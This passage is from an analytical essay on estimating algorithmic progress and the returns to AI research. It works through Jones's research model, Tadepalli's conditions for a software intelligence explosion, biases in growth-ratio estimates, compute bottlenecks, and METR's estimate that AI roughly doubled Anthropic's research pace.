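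The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older kind of network), gives a factor of 21.7, but the team measured a factor of only 7.9 when it made all the changes together. On a log scale, a third of the expected gain was missing, so adding up the growth rates of individual innovations would overstate progress. Published estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

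The team's explanation is that some innovations save more compute in large models than in small ones. It trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and measured their prediction error, leaving out the part that no model could avoid. The error fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs:

Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

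where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one.

The change from LSTMs to early Transformers improved algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 352, when extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023. Moving from Kaplan's rule for balancing model size and data to Hoffmann's contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. For a model trained with only 10^16 arithmetic operations, about a millionth of the 2023 figure, the same innovations gave a gain of about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. A well-funded company and a university laboratory would therefore have measured very different rates of algorithmic progress over the same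 period.

The rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train a series of Transformers with the same modern design, giving each one more compute than the last. The design includes mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each word. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because their advantage increases with scale. But they are always twice as efficient as a Transformer without mixture of experts, so against that baseline the growth rate is zero. An analyst who used the LSTM would report rapid algorithmic progress although the design never changed, and the measured progress would end if compute stopped growing.

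The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. That typical 2023 compute figure is tens of thousands of times larger than the compute used by the largest models in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% could lower the total gain to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold, even with the lines fixed at a point inside the measured range. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since far fewer researchers have tried to scale them up.

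The largest of these gains also came too early to explain METR's trend, which starts in 2019 with GPT-2, already a Transformer. The other two factors, 3.7 and 2.6, multiply to about 10. At 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues inferred from time horizons, efficiency would have grown about 1,800-fold in six years. Even the lower end of their interval gives more than 50-fold. Most of that progress must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from better data, post-training and reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues did not test how those gains depend on scale, so we can't yet tell from these experiments how much of METR's slope would remain if compute stopped growing.

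## Can growth rates reveal the returns to AI research?

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast covers only the period before AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without additional compute. The research organisation Forethought calls this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

In the standard model of research, whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Forecasters often estimate r by dividing one measured slope by another.

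### Why the threshold is 1

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

This is the equation behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, with R now standing for any research input, such as the number of researchers. A is again the efficiency of algorithms, and β is how much harder ideas become to find as it rises. The duplication exponent λ is below 1 if people working in parallel repeat some of each other's work, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth rate of efficiency is

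g_A = δ · R^λ / A^β

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and g_A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growing number of AI researchers, and growth slows.

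Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the one before. In a made-up example, r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 9.5 years. If β is 0.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 37 years. In practice, some limit that the equation leaves out would stop the process earlier. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on β.

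### Dividing one slope by another

If research input grows at the rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ·g_R and A^β at β·g_A. On a balanced path, research input and efficiency both grow at constant rates, so these two rates must be equal:

β·g_A = λ·g_R

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If research input grows by 0.6 log points a year and efficiency by 0.9, then r is 1.5. The same growth rates fit λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 or λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, so they determine the ratio λ/β but neither exponent.

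The calculation requires a period in which research input grew, and until recently nearly all of that growth came from hiring people. The result applies to a software intelligence explosion only if adding AI researchers has the same effect as adding human ones.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

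The tasks complement each other, so an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If only efficiency improved, the tasks left to people would eventually hold back the rest. If only capability improved, AI would spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding to the total. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both of the following returns exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

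capability returns = k · s · g_h / ( (1 − ω) · g_R )

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, and s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute. The elasticity of substitution, ω, is 0 if research tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and rises as tasks become easier to substitute for one another.

The tail index k converts horizon growth into automation. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizons. The method assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. It also assumes that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution:

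share of working hours in tasks longer than T ∝ T^(−k)

With k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31) = 60% of the work people still do. If people did 30% of the work when the horizon was 8 hours, they would do 12% at 16 hours and 5% at 32. The human share shrinks at the rate k·g_h. Dividing that rate by 1 − ω gives the growth rate of the ceiling that human tasks place on total research.

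| Input | Central value | Range | Uncertainty removed by knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (g_E) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research staff (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Horizon growth (g_h) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | about 0% |
| Software share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index (k) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks (ω) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

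The efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold. The capability returns are 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs. The efficiency returns had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws. The capability returns had a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and exceeded 1 in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

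The last column of the table shows the share of uncertainty about the outcome that learning each input exactly would remove, on average. Efficiency growth matters most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Horizon growth hardly matters, because its range is narrow and the capability condition usually holds anyway. So even a perfect measurement of METR's slope would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether this model predicts an explosion.

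The estimate of 3.45 for the capability returns is uncertain. It uses a value of k fitted to the 15 METR tasks with human timings that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting to tasks longer than one hour instead lowers k to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. METR also chose these tasks to test AI models, so their lengths may not match those of actual research work.

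No direct estimate of ω exists. Tadepalli took the value 0.61 from *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. With ω = 0 and k = 0.52, the capability returns would be 0.53, and the condition would fail.

The efficiency returns depend on which of several conflicting growth rates is used as the numerator. Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Dividing each estimate by 0.86 gives returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. Tadepalli acknowledges that the estimates also cover different periods from the growth in staff. Staff grew mostly after late 2022, while the estimate with the most weight covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the other three cover roughly the decade from 2012.

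### Other published estimates

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models in two ways. With the number of published papers as the research input, r was 1.89. The paper also proposed combining OpenAI's staff, which grew by 0.85 log points a year, with its compute, which grew by 1.3. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so the combined input grew by about 1.15. Dividing the paper's figure for efficiency growth, 1.1, by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. Changing the input therefore moves r from well above the threshold to slightly below it.

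*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) covers a wider range of software, including chess engines, SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) and linear optimisation programs. The next table also includes Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate, as Tadepalli reports it. The table's ranges aren't strictly comparable, because some are 90% intervals and others are 95% intervals or judgments.

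| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, papers as input | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, staff and compute as input | 0.96 | – |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Forethought | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
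| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear optimisation | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not all independent. For example, Erdil and colleagues rely on the finding that the compute needed to classify images halves every nine months, which is also one of Tadepalli's four efficiency estimates. *GATE* takes its r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues.

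### When research growth changes

The growth ratio equals r only on a balanced path. AI research has probably not been on one, because the leading companies began hiring much faster after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. In it, λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1. Research input and efficiency have both grown by 0.20 log points a year for a long time, and then the growth of research input jumps to 0.86.

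With λ = β = 1, the equation for dA/dt has an exact solution. If A is 1 at the time of the jump, then

A(t) = 1 + 0.20 · (e^(0.86·t) − 1) / 0.86

After three years A is 3.84, so efficiency has grown by ln 3.84 / 3 = 0.45 log points a year.

| Period after the jump | Research growth | Efficiency growth | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Year 2 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
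| Year 3 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| All three years | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Years 4 to 6 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

An analyst with three years of data would estimate r at 0.52 and conclude that it was too low for an explosion, although its true value is exactly at the threshold. The estimate also rises from year to year, which the analyst could mistake for rising returns to research.

The error would be larger if λ were smaller, because efficiency would take longer to catch up. With λ = β = 0.4, r is still 1, but the three-year estimate is only 0.34. Erdil and colleagues prove more generally that when research input rises steadily, the growth ratio approaches the true r as λ becomes large, but can be misleading when λ is small.

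A slowdown in research growth has the opposite effect. If research growth fell from 0.86 to 0.20 in the first example, efficiency would keep growing quickly for a while, and the three-year estimate of r would be 2.5.

Erdil and colleagues found an error of about this size in data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. Tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the growth ratio was 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to 255 efficiency measurements, allowing for random jumps, they got an r of 0.83 instead.

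The fitted exponents explain the difference. With λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, growth of 23% a year in testing would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency was growing almost three times as fast, so it was far from a balanced path.

The full fit requires much more data than most fields have. The equation has three unknown constants, and identifying them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, even without noise. Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear optimisation, so they started with deliberately vague assumptions about λ and β and updated them on that single figure. The resulting medians were 1% to 29% below the growth ratios. But with so little data, they could not check whether the equation described these fields.

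### Which inputs count

If an analyst leaves out a part of the research input that grows faster than the rest, the estimate of r is too high. Leaving out a slower-growing part makes it too low. Suppose that the true input, including compute for experiments, grows by 1.2 log points a year, and the analyst counts only headcount, which grows by 0.86. On a balanced path,

estimated r = true r × 1.2 / 0.86 = 1.4 × true r

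so r comes out 40% too high. A true r of 0.8 would appear as 1.1. Tadepalli uses headcount for the central estimate, because the model has no place for experimental compute. With the combined growth rate of 1.15, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

The errors from missing inputs and from leaving the balanced path can partly cancel. If research growth in the first example jumped from 0.20 to 1.2 and the analyst counted only 0.86, the three-year estimate would be 0.75. This is closer to the true value of 1 than the estimate from a correctly measured jump to 0.86, but only because the undercount offsets part of the error from leaving the balanced path.

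It is also unclear whose research to count. According to Tadepalli, the number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Using that figure as the denominator raises the efficiency returns to 4.4. One argument for a broad measure is that ideas spread between organisations and fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which came from computer vision and are now standard in language models. They suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r. But a broad count also includes much work that contributes nothing to language models.

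Erdil and colleagues note that the choice of how to measure research input matters most in new fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and can grow very quickly. They often couldn't tell from the data which measure predicts progress best, because none of them significantly improved the fit.

### Can more AI researchers make up for a lack of compute?

Even a correct value of r may not settle whether an explosion is possible, because AI could add researchers without adding chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible shortages that could weaken the feedback loop: people for the tasks AI can't do, and compute for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training new models.

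Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. If it is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a fixed amount of compute, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on effective research however many researchers there are. In the notation used above, their conditions for an explosion with fixed hardware are:

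| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − c) · r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas become easier to find |

Ho and Whitfill put c, the weight of compute in research, at about two thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. In the middle case, this cuts the effective returns to a third of their value, so even 1.89 becomes 0.63. They note that all their estimates would then fall below 1. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because it would allow explosive progress even with a constant number of human researchers.

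To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, so that

ln(compute per employee) = constant + elasticity · ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute would lead a company to use 28% more compute per employee. The second version measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

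The two results lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result. But they had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training every year. This assumption keeps the number of possible large experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

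The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold between a possible explosion and an implausible one.

### Progress with other causes

Like the learning curves that Nordhaus criticised, the growth ratio also credits research with progress that would have happened anyway. If efficiency grows by h log points a year for other reasons, then on a balanced path

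estimated r = true r + h / g_R

Suppose the true r is 0.6, research input grows by 0.86 log points a year, and ideas from outside the industry add 0.4 to annual efficiency growth. Efficiency then grows by 0.92 log points a year, and the estimate of r is 1.07. The growth rates and their ratio match Tadepalli's, but an explosion could not happen in this example.

Research input may also respond to progress. Investors put more money into a field when it looks promising, so fast progress can cause fast growth in research as well as result from it. An analyst may therefore overestimate the effect of research, or underestimate it if companies hire more people when progress stalls. Erdil and colleagues say that this problem could overturn even their chess result. The usual remedy is to find something that changes research input and affects progress only through that input, but they found nothing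 suitable.

Erdil and colleagues' analysis of the US economy shows that even a long series can provide little information when its variables grow together. Between 1948 and 2014, research input grew by about 5.2% a year and productivity by 1.4%, which gives a growth ratio of 0.27. The full fit gave almost the same value, 0.25. But productivity and research input had a correlation of 0.974, so for estimating λ and β separately, 67 yearly observations gave only about as much information as 3 independent ones. They couldn't even reject the hypothesis that λ was zero, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is therefore precise only under the assumption that research drives productivity.

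Applying the model to AI also takes it far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones designed it for economies whose research input grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that input many times over within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make almost unlimited progress within minutes, although real researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

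Ho and Whitfill therefore want AI researchers to run experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Because the budgets would be random, neither a shared trend nor how promising the field is could explain the differences. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Few organisations could afford to run that test at full scale.

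## Does faster progress show how much AI is speeding up AI research?

Without experiments like these, researchers have to infer AI's effect on AI research from how quickly the companies' models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts this with unusually good information. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with what they called unprecedented access to internal data. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

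METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

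METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to take the estimate on trust.

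### From a ratio of slopes to research productivity

Someone who says that AI has doubled the pace of research could mean three different things. The slope ratio compares progress now with progress earlier, whatever the cause. The AI-caused speed-up counts only the extra progress that is due to AI. The rise in research productivity is the factor by which AI multiplies effective research effort. This last figure is the largest if extra effort has diminishing returns. The three are related as follows:

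AI-caused speed-up = 1 + a · (slope ratio − 1)

rise in research productivity = (AI-caused speed-up)^(1/λ)

Here a is the share of the acceleration due to AI, and λ is the duplication exponent from the standard model of research. With METR's figures, the AI-caused speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If λ is 0.5, making progress 1.72 times as fast takes 1.72² ≈ 2.96 times as much research effort. The next table repeats the calculation for other slope ratios.

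| Slope ratio | AI-caused speed-up (a = 0.8) | Rise in research productivity (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgment) | 1.24 | 1.5-fold |
| 1.5 (low end of the AECI interval) | 1.40 | 2.0-fold |
| 1.9 (central AECI estimate) | 1.72 | 3.0-fold |
| 2.8 (high end of the AECI interval) | 2.44 | 6.0-fold |

The choice of λ matters about as much. A speed-up of 1.72 implies a 2.2-fold rise in productivity if λ is 0.7 and a 6.1-fold rise if λ is 0.3.

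These figures assume that all progress comes from research, but much of it comes from larger training runs, and METR found that training compute had not started to grow faster. Software improvements must then supply the whole acceleration. Tadepalli attributed 46% of growth in the time horizon to software. If the same share applied to AECI, and software progress sped up by a factor of x, then

0.54 + 0.46 · x = 1.72

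so x = 2.57. With λ = 0.5, research productivity would have to rise 6.6-fold instead of threefold.

METR gives a similar reason why a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have to increase enormously to cause one. The result therefore implies either a very large gain in productivity or another explanation for part of the acceleration.

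The speedup from a one-time gain in research productivity would also fade, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose that λ and β (how much harder ideas become to find) are both 0.5, and that algorithmic efficiency has been growing steadily by 1 log point a year. If research productivity suddenly triples and stays there, progress is 1.7 times as fast at first but only 1.3 times as fast a year later. Keeping up the initial pace for the whole year would require productivity to reach about six times its old level by the end.

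### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have several causes besides AI, including more staff, more compute for experiments, and better training methods. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI had linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. If AI caused only half of the present acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be a factor of 1.45 rather than 1.72.

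Even with complete data, the share of faster progress due to AI may not have a single value, because the effects of different causes can multiply. In a made-up case, a larger staff speeds up progress by a factor of 1.2 and AI by a factor of 1.58, which together give about 1.9. AI alone would have added 0.58 to the old pace of 1, or 65% of the total increase of 0.9. But removing AI while keeping the larger staff would lower the pace by 0.70, or 78% of the increase. Both percentages are correct, but they measure AI's effect at different staff sizes.

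A similar ambiguity affects comparisons with Anthropic's own estimates. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current pace of research with its earlier pace. A company may instead want to know how much slower its research would be today without AI. On METR's figures, AI contributes 0.72 of the current pace of 1.9, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI therefore makes research 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. This factor would be higher if AI was already helping before October 2025, for example 1.76 if AI supplied a tenth of the old pace.

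Anthropic made this second kind of comparison in its August 2026 Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the unpublished version of the report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

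The dispute over such a small difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already. The AECI result can't settle whether it has, because its interval includes 2 and the AI-caused part of the central estimate is below 2.

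### How firm is the 1.9?

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI is only 1.32.

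The ratio also depends on the earlier slope. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If it was 20% below normal, the acceleration relative to a normal pace is 1.9 × 0.8 = 1.52. Taking the measured earlier pace as 1, the normal pace would be 1.25, so a return to normal would account for 0.25 of the 0.9 increase. AI could then have caused at most 72% of the acceleration, rather than 80%.

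AECI's scale is another source of doubt. Doubling every score would double both slopes and leave their ratio unchanged, but a nonlinear change of scale would alter the ratio. For example, a frontier that rises by a steady 0.55 units a year on the usual scale appears to improve 1.73 times as fast each year as the year before on the exponential scale discussed earlier for ECI. An analyst using the exponential scale would find an acceleration almost as large as METR's.

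AECI also covers mostly tasks whose results are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged progress may have sped up only on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, not on "messy" ones. If Naam is right that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on tests, AECI exaggerates how much more useful the models have become to Anthropic's researchers.

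METR also lists reasons its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact. Automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

### What the unreleased models add

The earlier estimate of 1.7 came from Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae. It rose to 1.9 once METR added unreleased models. A simplified calculation shows how much a few recent models can matter. If the public models cover ten months at 1.7 times the old pace, they account for 17 months of progress at the old pace. An average of 1.9 over twelve months requires 22.8 months of progress, so the last two months must contribute the remaining 5.8, which is 2.9 times the old pace. METR fitted a line instead of comparing endpoints, so the actual figure would differ.

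An analyst can safely combine public and internal models only if both are dated the same way. Suppose public models are dated by their release, three months after training ends, and internal ones by the end of training. A chart that starts with a public model and ends a year later with an internal one then shows fifteen months of progress in twelve, so a true acceleration of 1.52 would appear as 1.9.

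The unreleased models matter most for determining whether Anthropic's progress sped up steadily or jumped once, when it built Claude Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the increase in ECI between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview into about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR has published only a lower bound of 16 hours, which can't confirm the 87-hour figure.

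If a jump explains the whole acceleration, Anthropic's future progress may be no faster than it was before the jump. The following table shows three hypothetical histories in which the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace.

| What happened during the year | Pace at the end of the year | Progress in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, plus a single jump worth 0.9 years | 1.0 | 1.0 years |
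| A constant faster pace | 1.9 | 1.9 years |
| A pace rising steadily from 1.0 to 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 years if the rise continues |

The Mythos jump seems too small to account for all of the 0.9 years the table requires. Eight months of progress in two months is a gain of six months, or 0.5 years, though the two calculations may use different baselines. The unreleased models are also evidence against a single step, but three models whose training ended within about four months of one another can't show whether the faster pace will last.

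### Twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as a company-wide acceleration.

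Suppose the employees were right about the tasks they give to AI. If AI makes a share f of their work k times as fast, the gain across all their work is

overall gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

With f = 0.8 and k = 12, they get only 3.75 times as much done, because the remaining fifth of the work still takes as long as before. Doubling k from 6 to 12 raises the overall gain only from 3.0 to 3.75. If λ is 0.5, a 3.75-fold rise in research effort makes software progress 1.9 times as fast. If software also accounts for 46% of all progress, a twelvefold gain on most tasks makes the company's models improve only 1.4 times as fast.

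Self-reports may be inaccurate even about the individual's own work. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February Risk Report, citing the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier evidence that people struggle to give calibrated answers. In METR's own survey, 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, according to the summary in METR's *Featured Research*. METR also gave reasons to doubt the size of that gain.

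Counts of code do not rely on anyone's impressions, but they measure only one part of research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the count measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

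A textbook formula shows why the result is plausible and why the value of the code matters:

research output = code^c × other work^(1−c)

where c is the share of time researchers spend on coding. If c is 0.4 and AI speeds up only the coding, 8 times as much code raises research output by 8^0.4, or 2.3 times. If the average new line is worth only half as much as an old one, the effective increase in code is fourfold and the gain falls to 1.7.

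Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI had the same effect as making all employees work 4 times as fast, AI progress at the company would be about 1.75 times as fast. This is roughly what the standard model gives with λ = 0.4. By the same conversion, METR's AI-caused speed-up of 1.72 would need employees to work 3.8 times as fast. The author's own tentative estimate of the employee speed-up was about 1.55, which would make progress only 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos, gave a similar speed-up of 1.6 for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

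The difference between 1.55 and 3.8 matters a lot for forecasts. The Redwood author would move the median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to 1.3 years away if shown evidence of a true fourfold gain. METR's result is weaker evidence for such a gain than it first appears, because part of the 1.9 may come from a low baseline or from causes other than AI. But a figure as low as 1.55 would be hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate.

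### Does a doubled pace mean that progress will keep accelerating?

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default. He defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster, and said that Anthropic would publish its own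 analysis in the coming weeks.

thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require a strong feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement even sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, examines whether such feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, as METR's *Notes* describe it.

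The standard model of research shows why METR's slope ratio doesn't answer that question. Suppose that each log point of algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by φ log points, and that the number of human researchers keeps growing at a constant rate. If φ·r is below 1, where r is the returns to research, progress eventually settles at a faster but constant pace:

long-run speed-up = 1 / (1 − φ·r)

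The product φ·r is the strength of the feedback. A strength of 0.42 gives a long-run speed-up of 1.72, which equals METR's estimate of the speed-up caused by AI. A strength of 0.5 gives 2, and 0.9 gives 10. Progress keeps accelerating without limit, as in an intelligence explosion, only if the strength is 1 or more. A permanent 1.72-fold speed-up would therefore need less than half the feedback strength that an intelligence explosion needs.

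But a loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a speed-up of 1.72 on its way to higher values. To distinguish the two cases, METR would need comparable estimates at several later dates. If the feedback is weak, the AI-caused speed-up should level off, but if the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, the speed-up should keep growing even when the company adds no staff or compute.
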